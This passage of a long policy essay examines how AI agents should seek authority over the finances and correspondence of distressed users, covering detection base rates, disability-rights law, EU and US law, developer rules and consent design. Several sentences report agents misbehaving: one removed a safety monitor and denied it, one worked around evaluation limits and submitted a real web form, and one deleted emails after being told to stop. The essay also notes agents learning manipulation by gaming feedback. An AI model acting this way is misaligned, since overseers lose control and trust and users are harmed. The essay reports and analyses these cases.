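Raising sensitivity barely changes the share of flags that are correct, because nearly all the false ones come from the 299,000 people who aren't severely vulnerable. Most flags will be correct only if specificity is very high, and the change in Verily's results shows how easily a filter can lose specificity on unfamiliar messages. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters would raise many false alarms where crises are rare, so people should check the alerts.

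The widowed user probably counts as moderately vulnerable, which is more common. At a rate of 1 in 55, about 25% of the first detector's flags would be correct if its accuracy stayed the same. The true share is probably lower, because moderate distress is probably harder to detect.

Even a correct flag shows only that the user is in distress. If a quarter of severely vulnerable users lacked the capacity to decide, roughly the proportion of depressed inpatients with impaired abilities, only 225 of the 15,850 flags (1.4%) would correctly identify someone in crisis who also couldn't decide. The comparison with inpatients is loose, but even if the proportion were much higher, most flags would still be for people entitled to make the decision.

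The circumstances of a request can make a flag more informative. If one in ten people asked for broader authority just after an overdraft notice are severely vulnerable, two-thirds of the same detector's flags would be correct. Much of that improvement comes from knowing when the agent is asking, which the developer can know without analysing anyone's mood.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. An unnecessary helpline banner wastes a few seconds of a novelist's time, whereas a capable adult loses control of part of their life if their agent refuses to accept their instructions.

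### Costs to the people being checked

The detector has to examine everyone to find 900 vulnerable people. It also has to keep notes to find people whose distress emerges gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that record signs of serious risk in one conversation for use in another. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, which is good but leaves room for mistakes about someone's mental state.

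A record that a user seemed unable to decide about money would be more dangerous if it left the company. A creditor or an insurer might want it. In variant C, the son could use it to argue that he should run his parent's accounts. Users may also stop admitting despair if they learn that doing so can make them lose control of their money, which would leave both the detector and anyone trying to help with less information.

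The check can also insult people. "You seem too upset to decide this" is hard to read three weeks after a funeral, particularly if it's wrong. DiPaola and Calo criticise laws that treat vulnerability as a fixed status, and cite the bioethicist Florencia Luna's description of it as "a layer and not a label". They imagine a man who drinks heavily after a trauma and is often open to exploitation, but belongs to no group that the law protects. A permanent "vulnerable user" label could fail to cover him in a bad week, yet still apply to the widowed user years later.

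Some users resent even mild protection. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could move emotional messages to a different model mid-chat. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged strong reactions and said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when asked. Refusing to let someone delegate their bills would interfere with their life much more than changing which model replies.

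Judging whether users can consent may do the most serious harm to people who depend on an agent for their independence. Suppose a man with recurrent depression can't open his post for weeks at a time. He can live alone if an agent pays his bills and answers his letters; otherwise his brother has to manage his money. If a detector blocks new permissions whenever he writes hopeless messages, he loses help when he most needs it. Even if the detector is right about his mood, it would be a mistake to assume that he can't decide who should handle his post.

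### Article 12

Disabled people have long objected to rules of this kind. Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and exercise them, for example by signing a contract. The article requires states to give disabled people the support they need to exercise their legal capacity, and to ensure their equal right to control their finances. Any safeguards must be proportionate, free of conflicts of interest, and as brief as possible.

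The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) interprets the article strictly. It distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning a person's decision-making skills, and holds that weak skills never justify removing legal capacity. The committee rejects three common grounds for doing so, and each has a likely equivalent in an agent:

- Under the status approach, people lose legal capacity because of a diagnosis. An agent would do something similar if it refused permissions to anyone who mentioned schizophrenia.
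- Under the outcome approach, they lose it because they made a choice that others think is bad. An agent that treated a generous grant of authority as proof of confusion would follow the same reasoning.
- Under the functional approach, they lose it because they seem unable to understand or weigh information. An agent would adopt this approach if it refused users who failed questions about the four abilities.

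Many capacity laws, including the Mental Capacity Act, use the functional approach. The committee objects that authorities apply it in a way that discriminates against disabled people, and that it assumes authorities can accurately assess the "inner-workings of the human mind". The second objection applies even more strongly to a classifier that has read a few messages than to a psychiatrist who has spent an hour with a patient.

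The convention binds states, and a company that declines broader access doesn't remove anyone's legal capacity. The user can still sign contracts and instruct their bank. But the committee expects states to stop private parties from interfering with legal capacity. If banks, shops and agents all relied on similar detectors, a flagged person could find it very hard to exercise their legal rights, even though they would still have all of them.

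Many scholars think the committee goes too far. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* calls its interpretation "particularly radical" and notes that the law has required some level of mental ability since at least Roman times. If a delirious patient signs away a house, for example, enforcing the signature doesn't seem to respect anything the patient cares about. The committee answers that when serious efforts to learn what someone wants have failed, others should follow the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences, not their supposed best interests.

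That answer leaves a difficulty because the committee doesn't define "will and preferences" precisely, as *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* points out. Tonight the widowed user wants to hand everything over, but for forty years they may have preferred to guard their savings. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* argues that instructions people give in advance should be able to override what they currently want. It also notes that other UN bodies, including the Human Rights Committee, disagree with the call to abolish all decision-making on another person's behalf. *Promoting human rights in mental healthcare* (Stavert and Szmukler, 2023) calls the continuing dispute the "Geneva impasse".

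A developer doesn't have to settle this debate. Someone who can't understand a grant of authority hasn't given morally valid consent to it, and the critics seem right that support can't always change this. But that doesn't mean the company asking for the authority should test the user's capacity. Even people who accept capacity tests usually want an assessor who gains nothing from the result.

### Supported decision-making

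The committee's alternative is supported decision-making, in which other people help someone make a decision but don't make it for them. Disabled people may choose trusted supporters, get information in a form they understand, or plan ahead for times when they can't communicate their wishes. They can refuse support or change supporters whenever they like. The committee also wants protection against undue influence, provided it respects "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

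The sister could support the widowed user by going through the three powers and asking what problem each is meant to solve. The user might still grant all three, even if the sister disapproved. An assistant can also support many decisions, for instance by explaining a letter from the bank. But it is poorly suited to support a decision about its own powers, because its developer has the conflict of interest that Article 12 requires states to exclude.

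OpenAI's Trusted Contact has some features of this model. The user chooses the contact, the contact has to agree, and either can end the arrangement. A similar arrangement for money could let users name someone to discuss large grants of financial authority with, and the agent wouldn't need to estimate the user's mental state. It would have to be optional, and the contact should not be able to veto a grant, because they would then be making the decision rather than helping the user make it.

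Support has weaknesses too. Some people have nobody to ask, and in variant C the obvious supporter is the son who is applying the pressure. To guard against this problem, the committee requires a way for third parties to challenge a supporter's actions, but an app would struggle to provide one. *Supported decision‐making interventions in mental healthcare* (Francis, Johnson and Wilson, 2024) also describes wide agreement that patients should take part in decisions about their care, but slow progress in practice.

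### Screening the request

A developer can avoid most of these problems by assessing the request instead of the user. The developer would consider how much authority the agent is requesting, how long it would last and how easily the user could undo the agent's actions. A single $180 payment would need little protection, while ongoing authority to write to creditors would need much more. The safeguards for a given request would be the same for every user, whether or not they were grieving.

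The developer can apply the same safeguards to every user based on what its agent asks for, which it already knows, so it needs no private information and nobody has to be told that they seem unfit to decide. Equal treatment also fits the committee's principle that any limits on legal capacity must apply to everyone on the same basis. Most importantly, the safeguards reach people whom a distress detector wouldn't flag. The coders who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment weren't selected for distress, and neither were the volunteers who approved unsafe requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

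The main disadvantage of screening requests is the burden on people who don't need protection. Suppose that 6,000 of the 300,000 interactions include a request for broad authority, and that 20 of those users are severely vulnerable. The detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 18 of them and 299 others, so 317 people would face extra steps. Screening requests would put all 6,000 through those steps, including the 2 vulnerable users whom the detector missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the steps are and how many of the 5,980 users who aren't severely vulnerable would otherwise have agreed to something they misunderstood. Extra steps can also be harder for disabled people, so the steps may need adjusting for some users.

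Screening requests misses harms that depend on the person. A $180 payment is minor for most people but could be next week's food money for some. Screening also misses small grants of authority that add up to a large one, unless the developer counts them together. A delay may do little in variant B, and in variant C the son can wait until it ends.

It would also be unreasonable to ignore what users say outright. If the widowed user writes, "I don't understand any of this, just take it", the agent can tell that they haven't understood the request without guessing at their state of mind. It can explain again or postpone the request.

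Less explicit signs of distress can reasonably affect whether the agent asks, but not whether it accepts the user's own instructions. If a detector only stops the agent from raising the subject tonight, 14,950 false alarms mean that many people don't receive a request they never asked for. Blocking requests that users make themselves would override those people's decisions about their own affairs. Not asking also has a drawback, since some people would have welcomed the offer and may not know the option exists. They should still be able to find it in the settings and turn it on, with the same safeguards as anyone else.

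## What do the law and developers' own rules require?

Developers can choose how to screen authority requests, within legal limits. European privacy law sets conditions for consent, the EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, and contract law can undo an improperly obtained agreement. None of these rules was written with an agent's request for more power in mind. The rules also differ from country to country, so this discussion assumes for now that the widowed user lives in the EU.

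### Consent under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. The assistant's request does better on some of these conditions than on others:

- Consent is freely given only if the person can refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. It is doubtful if a company makes a service depend on data that the service doesn't need. If the assistant would stop drafting emails unless the user opened their bank records to it, the consent would probably fail.
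- Specific consent relates to a stated purpose. Where separate choices would be appropriate, the GDPR's recitals presume that a single yes to everything isn't free. One "Allow" button for bills, transfers and letters to creditors is weak on this point.
- To be informed, the person must at least know who will use the data and why. A written request has to be in plain language and stand apart from other matters.
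- Unambiguous consent needs a clear act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, but tapping a button does.

The recitals also say that consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power. They give the example of a public authority, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings national regulators together, adds employers. Neither presumes an imbalance between an app company and its customers. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's dominant market position doesn't rule out valid consent but is an important factor in judging it. The Board's guidelines may also cover emotional dependence, a different kind of imbalance, because they treat consent as invalid whenever inappropriate pressure or influence prevents someone from exercising their free will.

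People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. If a user can grant access with one tap, they shouldn't have to search three menus to end it. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful.

Asking more often isn't a reliable way to comply, because users tire of frequent prompts. Too many prompts may also fail to meet regulators' expectations under the GDPR, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

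### Data processing and authority to act

Consent that meets every GDPR requirement still covers only what the company may do with personal data. It doesn't authorise the assistant to promise anything to a creditor. The user could agree to let the assistant read bank statements without allowing it to make payments.

A company could also comply with the GDPR without meeting its test for consent, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. Another ground is that the company needs the data to perform a contract with the person. If the user asks the assistant to pay the $180 electricity bill, the company may not need separate consent to read the account number. Sensitive data, such as emails about the user's health, needs a further justification, which is often explicit consent.

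The two permissions also end differently. If the user withdraws consent to data processing, the company must stop any use of the data that relied on that consent. If the user withdraws the assistant's authority, the assistant can no longer send new letters, but a repayment agreement that a creditor has already accepted may remain in force.

The inbox also contains other people's information, and the user can't consent for the sister who wrote about her divorce. The GDPR doesn't protect dead people's data, although individual countries may. It therefore doesn't cover most of what the assistant reads about Sam, unless the information also reveals something about the user, as an email about a joint debt would.

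### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

The AI Act addresses influence more directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in certain harmful ways. To show that an authority request broke this ban, a regulator would have to establish four things:

1. The assistant used such a technique. An honest request doesn't qualify, even at 2 a.m. "Sam would hate to see you struggling with this" might, and so might an invented deadline.
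2. The technique's aim or effect was to distort the user's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The company need not have intended this.
3. It led the user to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A user who had decided on Sunday to hand over the bills would be a poor example.
4. The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to. Paying $180 from savings wouldn't be enough. Losing most of the savings or taking on a large debt could be.

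The second and third elements would be hard to prove. A company could cite Google DeepMind's finance experiments, in which adding manipulative tactics made no detectable difference, to argue that its line about Sam didn't matter. The company's own tests might provide better evidence, if they showed that users accepted the request much more often when it included the line.

The European Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025. Under these non-binding guidelines, a system can break the first ban even if nobody designed it to manipulate, for example because it learned manipulative tactics by gaming human feedback. That would cover an assistant that was trained with taps of "Allow" as feedback and learned to pressure lonely users. Financial harm also counts, and how long it lasts and how vulnerable the victim was are relevant factors.

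A second ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator doesn't have to show that the system used a special technique or impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. It must still show that the system materially distorted behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

Bereavement isn't on the list. According to the guidelines, even a temporary situation such as over-indebtedness can count, but loneliness can't, because anyone may experience it. Grief probably doesn't count either. One overdraft is hardly over-indebtedness, so the second ban might not protect the widowed user unless they were also elderly, disabled or deep in debt. Under the guidelines, the first ban could still apply if an AI system exploits loneliness using a manipulative or deceptive technique.

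Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No fine under either ban appears to be public as of early December 2026, so it is unclear how strictly regulators will interpret "significant harm". Privacy regulators have acted sooner. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million, partly because it had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data.

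### Consumer law and deceptive interfaces

An older European law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, may fit the widowed user's case better. Under the directive, one sign of an aggressive practice is that a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, and the death of a spouse surely qualifies. But the directive covers decisions about buying, paying for, keeping or using rights over a product, and it is unsettled whether giving an agent more access counts as one. The argument that it does is stronger if the wider access comes with a paid plan. A regulator would also have to show that the company knew of the death, which again raises the question of whether a company knows what only its software has read.

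Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, points to another rule, the Digital Services Act's ban on interfaces that impair a user's free and informed choice. That ban applies only to online platforms, meaning services such as social networks and marketplaces that spread users' material to the public, so it probably doesn't cover a private assistant.

In the United States, California's privacy law comes closest to the GDPR. It defines consent in almost the same four terms and excludes agreement obtained through a "dark pattern", an interface that substantially subverts or impairs a person's autonomy or choice. California's regulations also require symmetry, so the more private option can't take longer to choose than the less private one. A screen where "Always allow" takes effect at once but every refusal prompts another question would probably violate that rule.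 But like the GDPR, the law governs personal information, not an agent's power to make payments.

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, has little to do with permissions. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law excludes software used only for productivity and similar purposes, but the assistant in variant B might still count as a companion because it listens to the user every night. New York's law requires reminders during long conversations that the companion isn't human. These may correct a user's belief that the companion is a person, but the widowed user already knows the assistant is software and trusts it anyway.

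The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which would include a false statement in an authority request. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company would argue that the user could have avoided the injury by tapping "Not now".

### Who is bound when the authority was defective

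Suppose the assistant writes to a creditor and agrees that the user will pay $50 a month. Legally, the assistant isn't an agent. Rida explains that software has no legal personality in European law and is only a means of expressing someone's will. The assistant's acts, including this agreement, bind the user if they fall within the authority the user gave, but generally not if they exceed it.

A user can challenge the grant of authority on grounds such as mistake or misrepresentation. For mistake, English law rarely releases adults from a document they signed without reading it properly, unless the document was radically different from what they believed it to be and they had taken reasonable care. Someone in Matt Robb's position, who assumed the agent would check with him, would struggle to show either. He would do better to argue that the permission screen misled him, because even an innocent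 false statement can make an agreement voidable. A voidable agreement stands until the misled person cancels it, and they can lose the right to cancel by waiting too long.

Fraud and duress also usually make an agreement voidable. The French Civil Code counts it as duress to exploit someone's dependence on you to obtain an agreement they would not otherwise have made, if you gain a manifestly excessive advantage from it. This rule closely fits variant B. Months of confiding may show dependence, but the user would also have to show that the company exploited it and gained such an advantage. Access to an inbox has no obvious price, so a court would have to decide what counts as excessive.

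Cancelling the agreement with the company may not free the user from the creditor. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, people can be bound by acts they never authorised if they led an outsider to believe that they had. That impression must come from the user, not merely from the assistant's claim to have authority. But a creditor who has corresponded with the user's email address for years, and then receives the first $50, has good reason to believe the user authorised the promise. The user may then have to keep paying and claim compensation from the company.

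If the debt was Sam's alone, the user may have another defence. In English law, an offer to pay someone else's debt isn't binding until the creditor accepts it and gives something in return. A promise not to pursue Sam's estate might count as giving something in return.

American and French law differ on contracts made under duress from a third person. Under the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law, the victim can generally cancel the contract unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and either gave something of value or relied materially on the agreement. Under French law, duress is a ground for annulment no matter who applied it. The American rule is closer to Kiener's view of third-party threats, and the French rule is closer to Millum's.

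European digital identity wallets could make these disputes easier to settle, though not always in the user's favour. Rida describes electronic certificates that state, for example, that an agent may spend up to €100 on someone's behalf. A shop could check the limit before accepting an order, which would help a user whose agent overspends. But the certificate can't show whether the user was coerced or confused when issuing it, and checking it would strengthen the shop's claim to have relied on it in good faith.

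### OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules

Developers have also written rules for their own models, some stricter than the law. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement.

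The 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has the most detailed rules on authority. Before the model starts a complex task, it and the user should share a clear understanding of what it may do, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before booking a business trip. The model must not exceed the agreed scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. Every scope must also have an end time, which is hard to reconcile with an "Always allow" button that grants permission indefinitely.

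The 2025 edition explicitly lets a model ask for broader authority. If a broader scope is necessary, or would "substantially improve results", the model should tell the user and seek approval. The widowed user's assistant would easily meet that threshold, since control of every account would surely help it manage the bills. The rule also treats the user's approval as sufficient and sets no condition about the state they are in when they give it.

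Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two editions similar in practice. One addition partly fills that gap. The model should now consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think, and can help them reflect. OpenAI's example is someone who might regret sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. At 2 a.m., the assistant could therefore point out that the letters can wait until Sunday, but it couldn't refuse to pay the bill on the grounds that the user will regret it.

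The protection may also be weaker now that users can explicitly override the rule on limiting side effects, which used to bind everyone. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it made no practical difference. It could matter for a distressed user, because an agent might take "just do whatever it takes" as an explicit override.

The new guidance on context is more helpful. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that a model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. An agent that pays bills automatically should still ask if the payee's bank details have changed. It also shouldn't include things the user has confided in messages where they don't belong, so a letter to a creditor shouldn't mention that the user can't sleep.

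The two companies' rules compare as follows:

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy | Claude may persuade with evidence and relevant, accurate appeals, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses; businesses can't direct it to use false urgency or threats against users' interests |
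| Emotional reliance | The 2025 edition tells the model not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on it | Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person's other sources of support |
| Authorised scope | The 2025 edition forbids going beyond the agreed scope without approval | Claude should not take high-stakes actions that the people directing it have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked |
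| Power beyond the task | The 2025 edition forbids pursuing data, credentials or other resources as an end in itself | Claude should not seek power in unauthorised ways, and should be willing to refuse power it shouldn't have |

The last entry matters most when an agent asks for authority. OpenAI's rule limits what the model tries to get, whereas Anthropic's also covers power that a user offers. If the widowed user wrote, "Take everything, I don't care", Claude would have a reason to accept less than was offered. Neither company explains in these rules how a model should tell when a distressed person is offering too much. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases.

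These documents also aren't contracts with users, so a user normally can't sue when a model fails to follow them. A regulator might consider it deceptive for a company to publish a promise and then ignore it, but both companies describe their documents largely as aims.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. When it tested compliance with an earlier edition, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. That average doesn't measure how often a model breaks the rule against exceeding its scope. A week before the October update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

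Anthropic has also reported that when Claude couldn't finish an evaluation task as given, it sometimes worked around the restriction, and once submitted a form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Neely (2026), in *Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task*, notes that Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all internal evaluations until its monitoring is proven. This limited what the model could do, whether or not it obeyed a rule.

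An agent can fail to follow even a clear instruction from an expert. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval before acting. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), her inbox was so large that the instruction apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory. The agent began deleting emails and continued after she told it from her phone to stop, so she ran to her computer. The widowed user's assistant might lose a limit such as "don't write to creditors" in the same way, unless the software around the model enforces it.

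### The rules applied to the widowed user

| | Variant A: distress | Variant B: reliance on the assistant | Variant C: the son's pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Weak consent if one tap covers several purposes | Also doubtful if reliance prevents a free choice | Invalid if the pressure prevents a free choice |
| AI Act | Doesn't reach an honest request | Reaches manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm | Doesn't reach the son's own threats |
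| Consumer law | Applies if the company knowingly exploits the death | The same | Applies only to the company's conduct |
| Contract law | Incapacity may release the user | Undue influence or, in France, abuse of dependence | Duress, depending on the country and on what the company knew |
| Developers' rules | Encourage reflection before a decision | Discourage emotional reliance | Limit the assistant's own conduct, but can't make the son stop |

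The user in variant A has the least legal protection if the assistant asked honestly and the user had mental capacity. If the user lacked capacity, English law would still hold them to a contract unless the other side knew or should have known. That exception might apply to the company, because its assistant has read the emails to the funeral director and the message at 1:50 a.m. It probably wouldn't apply to the creditor, which saw only a polite letter. The user could therefore be free of the assistant's terms but still bound by the repayment plan.

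In variant B, more rules apply, but each requires evidence that is hard to get. A court can presume undue influence from trust and an unusually broad grant of authority, while the AI Act's first ban requires proof of a prohibited technique and its effect. The user would probably do better in civil court than by complaining to an AI regulator, although a regulator can order a company to change its product for everyone.

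In variant C, the result depends heavily on where the user lives. In France, the son's threat to take the car could be enough to annul the grant even if the company didn't know about the threat. In much of the United States, the company could hold the user to the grant if it had relied on it in good faith and had no reason to know of the threat. An email containing the threat, in an inbox the assistant reads every day, might give the company reason to know.

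## How should a request for authority be designed?

Courts and regulators mostly act after a bad grant of authority has caused harm, so the widowed user's best protection is a well-designed request. Medicine and law offer models for most of the safeguards a company could use. The evidence for these safeguards shows only how similar measures have worked elsewhere, because it doesn't come from distressed people answering an AI agent.

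### The smallest sufficient grant

An assistant that needs to pay one bill can ask for permission to pay only that bill. Security engineers call this least privilege. The medical counterpart is specific consent. A patient who agrees to a hernia repair hasn't agreed to other surgery the doctor thinks useful. *From Chat to Agent* (2026) proposes permissions for AI agents that cover a single task, and Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send email.

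Small grants of authority protect even people who don't read the request. If the widowed user taps "Allow" without looking, permission to make one $180 payment can cost them at most $180.

People who get too many requests for authority stop reading them. A company can send fewer by asking mainly about actions that reach other people and can't be undone. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students rate, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted an agent to ask first. The average was 4.65 for sending an email to a professor, but only 2.40 for working out which version of an assignment to submit, although the researchers had designed the second task to have higher stakes. In the second task, the agent only identified the file, so students could check its answer before anything happened. The study can't establish what bereaved people would want, but if they have the same preference, the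 assistant could pay routine bills under one permission and still show the user every letter to a creditor before sending it.

### Limits on time and amount

When a task will recur, the company can limit how much the agent may spend and for how long, as banks do with card limits. In *Hammond v Osborn*, the bank mandate used to pay for Dennis Pritler's groceries had no limit, so his neighbour could also sign herself a cheque for £33,000. A monthly cap of £1,000 would have blocked that cheque without affecting the groceries.

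A request for authority to make payments should include a total spending limit and an end date as well as a limit on each payment. An assistant that may pay up to $200 a bill could spend $6,000 in 30 days by making one payment a day. If the permission also has a $600 monthly limit and ends after three months, the user can lose at most $1,800. These figures are illustrative, and the right ones depend on the household's bills.

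Limits protect the user only if something enforces them. Summer Yue told her agent to wait for approval, but the instruction apparently dropped out of its working memory. Ordinary software can enforce a limit without relying on the AI model's memory, for example by rejecting any payment over a spending cap. Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, 12 enforce permissions in this predictable way or by asking the user each time. None has a mathematical proof that its enforcement works.

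A limit can stop the assistant from acting when the user needs it to. A heating bill may exceed the cap in January, or the authority may expire while the user is ill. The assistant can ask for a one-off approval in the first case and warn the user a week before the authority expires in the second.

### A neutral screen

Companies can take the request out of the conversation and put it on a separate screen, with wording that staff have written in advance and that is the same for everyone. For household bills, the screen might read:

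> May the assistant pay household bills from your current account for three months? It could pay up to $200 a bill and $600 a month. It could not move your savings or write to people you owe money to. If you say no, nothing else will change. You can turn this off at any time.

The two buttons would be the same size, and a refusal would not lead to another question. The screen would not mention Sam or how well the assistant knows the user.

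This resembles the rule that someone outside the treatment relationship should ask dependent patients to join a trial. Zhan and colleagues found that people disclosed much less on a form than to a prying chatbot, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the full details. This evidence is indirect because neither study tested a request from a trusted confidant.

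Neutral wording can become less neutral if the company keeps revising it to get more users to accept. The company would do better to choose the version that leaves most users able to say, a day later, what they allowed.

Users can't ask a fixed screen questions, which is its main drawback for them. The assistant could still explain, for example, whether the permission covers rent, but it should decline to advise on whether to agree. Some users will also need the company to provide the text in another form, such as audio.

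### The power of attorney certificate

English law has a more demanding model for large grants. A lasting power of attorney lets a person, called the donor, authorise someone else, called the attorney, to make decisions about the donor's money or health. The attorney doesn't have to be a lawyer. The power can continue after the donor loses capacity, when the donor can no longer correct a mistake. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* therefore requires the document to include standard information about its effect, and the donor must state that they have read it or had someone read it to them. A third person must also certify that, in their opinion, three things are true when the donor signs:

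1. The donor understands the purpose of the document and the scope of the authority.
2. Nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to make the donor create the power.
3. Nothing else would prevent the document from creating it.

The attorney can't give this certificate. Under the regulations in *Part 2 Lasting Powers of Attorney*, the donor may choose someone who has known them personally for at least two years, or someone with suitable professional skills, such as a doctor, solicitor or social worker. The regulations exclude relatives of the donor or the attorney, business partners and employees of either, and anyone who runs or works at the donor's care home.

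In 2023 a court had to decide how much the certifier must do. 3PB Barristers' *Court of Protection Property and Affairs Update* describes the donor as a 92-year-old woman with three children. Fieldings Porter's *Ruling that LPAs not valid upheld* reports that she had made powers in favour of her daughter alone, but told an official visitor that she wanted all three children to make decisions together, and could not explain why she had named only one. The evidence showed only that the certifier had asked whether she was happy with the document. Mrs Justice Lieven rejected the argument that a completed certificate was enough, in the judgment reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *LPAs*. She held that the certifier must actually form an opinion on the three points, because a donor might have capacity but not have read the document.

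An "Are you sure?" screen has the same weakness as asking someone whether they are happy. A person assessing the widowed user's consent would ask what the assistant could do next month and whether anybody was pushing the user to agree. The company's staff and assistants would not be independent enough to do this, because they are on the side receiving authority, like the attorney in a power of attorney. The sister couldn't certify a power of attorney either, because she is a relative. She can still help the user decide, but an old friend or a debt adviser would be a more independent check.

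There is little evidence of how well certificates work. The Ministry of Justice's *Modernising Lasting Powers of Attorney* (2022) calls the certificate provider one of the main protections against fraud and abuse, but acknowledges that the provider doesn't have to be present when the donor signs. *Modernising lasting powers of attorney* reports that in government user research, everyone the researchers spoke to was unsure what a certificate provider is. The Office of the Public Guardian, which registers these powers, received 13,183 concerns about suspected abuse in the year covered by its *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), when its register held about 10.6 million powers. It accepted 3,645 of the concerns for investigation, and 13% of investigations led to court action. Reported abuse therefore seems uncommon, but many registered powers may not be in use, victims may not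 report abuse, and nobody knows how many bad grants the certificates prevented.

Certification requires the user to find a certifier, discuss their finances with them and sometimes pay a fee. The ministry refused to require professional certifiers because it wanted powers of attorney to stay affordable. A certificate would be excessive for authority to pay $600 a month in household bills, but more reasonable for authority to control all the user's savings or take on debts.

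Even for those large grants of authority, a certifier who can refuse has something close to a veto, and supported decision-making is meant to leave the decision with the user. A company could instead require the user to talk privately with an independent person before deciding. If the independent person reported a threat, the company could no longer claim that it had no reason to know about it.

### Waiting and confirming

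A waiting period delays the effect of consent. Before anyone can use a lasting power of attorney, the Office of the Public Guardian must register it, and registration includes four weeks in which people can object. The Ministry of Justice's 2021 consultation paper, *Modernising Lasting Powers of Attorney*, reports that donors withdrew about 3,300 applications in 2019–20, or 0.36% of those received. Few donors may have withdrawn because most had decided carefully beforehand, since people take six months on average to make one of these powers. But users tended to see the wait as slow processing and may not have realised they could use it to reconsider. In 2017, 83% of the documents named nobody for the applicant to notify, so in many cases no friend or relative knew there was anything to object to.

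The government decided in 2022 to keep the waiting period, partly as a cooling-off period for donors. An app that silently waited two days would probably have the same weakness. It would do better to ask the user again after the two days and treat no reply as a refusal.

Answering that second question is a form of ratification, which means confirming an earlier consent under better conditions. Similarly, in contract law, someone who agreed under undue influence can affirm the agreement once they are free of that influence. In some emergency research, doctors enrol patients who can't consent and ask them later whether they want to continue.

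Ratification works best before the assistant has used its new authority. In Yang's experiment, most people who had meant to cancel an investment but had sent a letter suspending it said afterwards that they wanted a suspension. The widowed user might likewise approve of a repayment plan mainly because it already exists. If the assistant has already acted, the company should ask separately whether the user accepts what the assistant did and whether it may continue. A yes to the second question authorises future payments but doesn't show that the earlier ones were permissible when the assistant made them.

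Waiting can cost the user late fees, and confirming gives a tired person one more decision. No study shows how long a bereaved person needs, so two days is an illustrative choice that allows time for some sleep and a phone call.

### Rules for a later crisis

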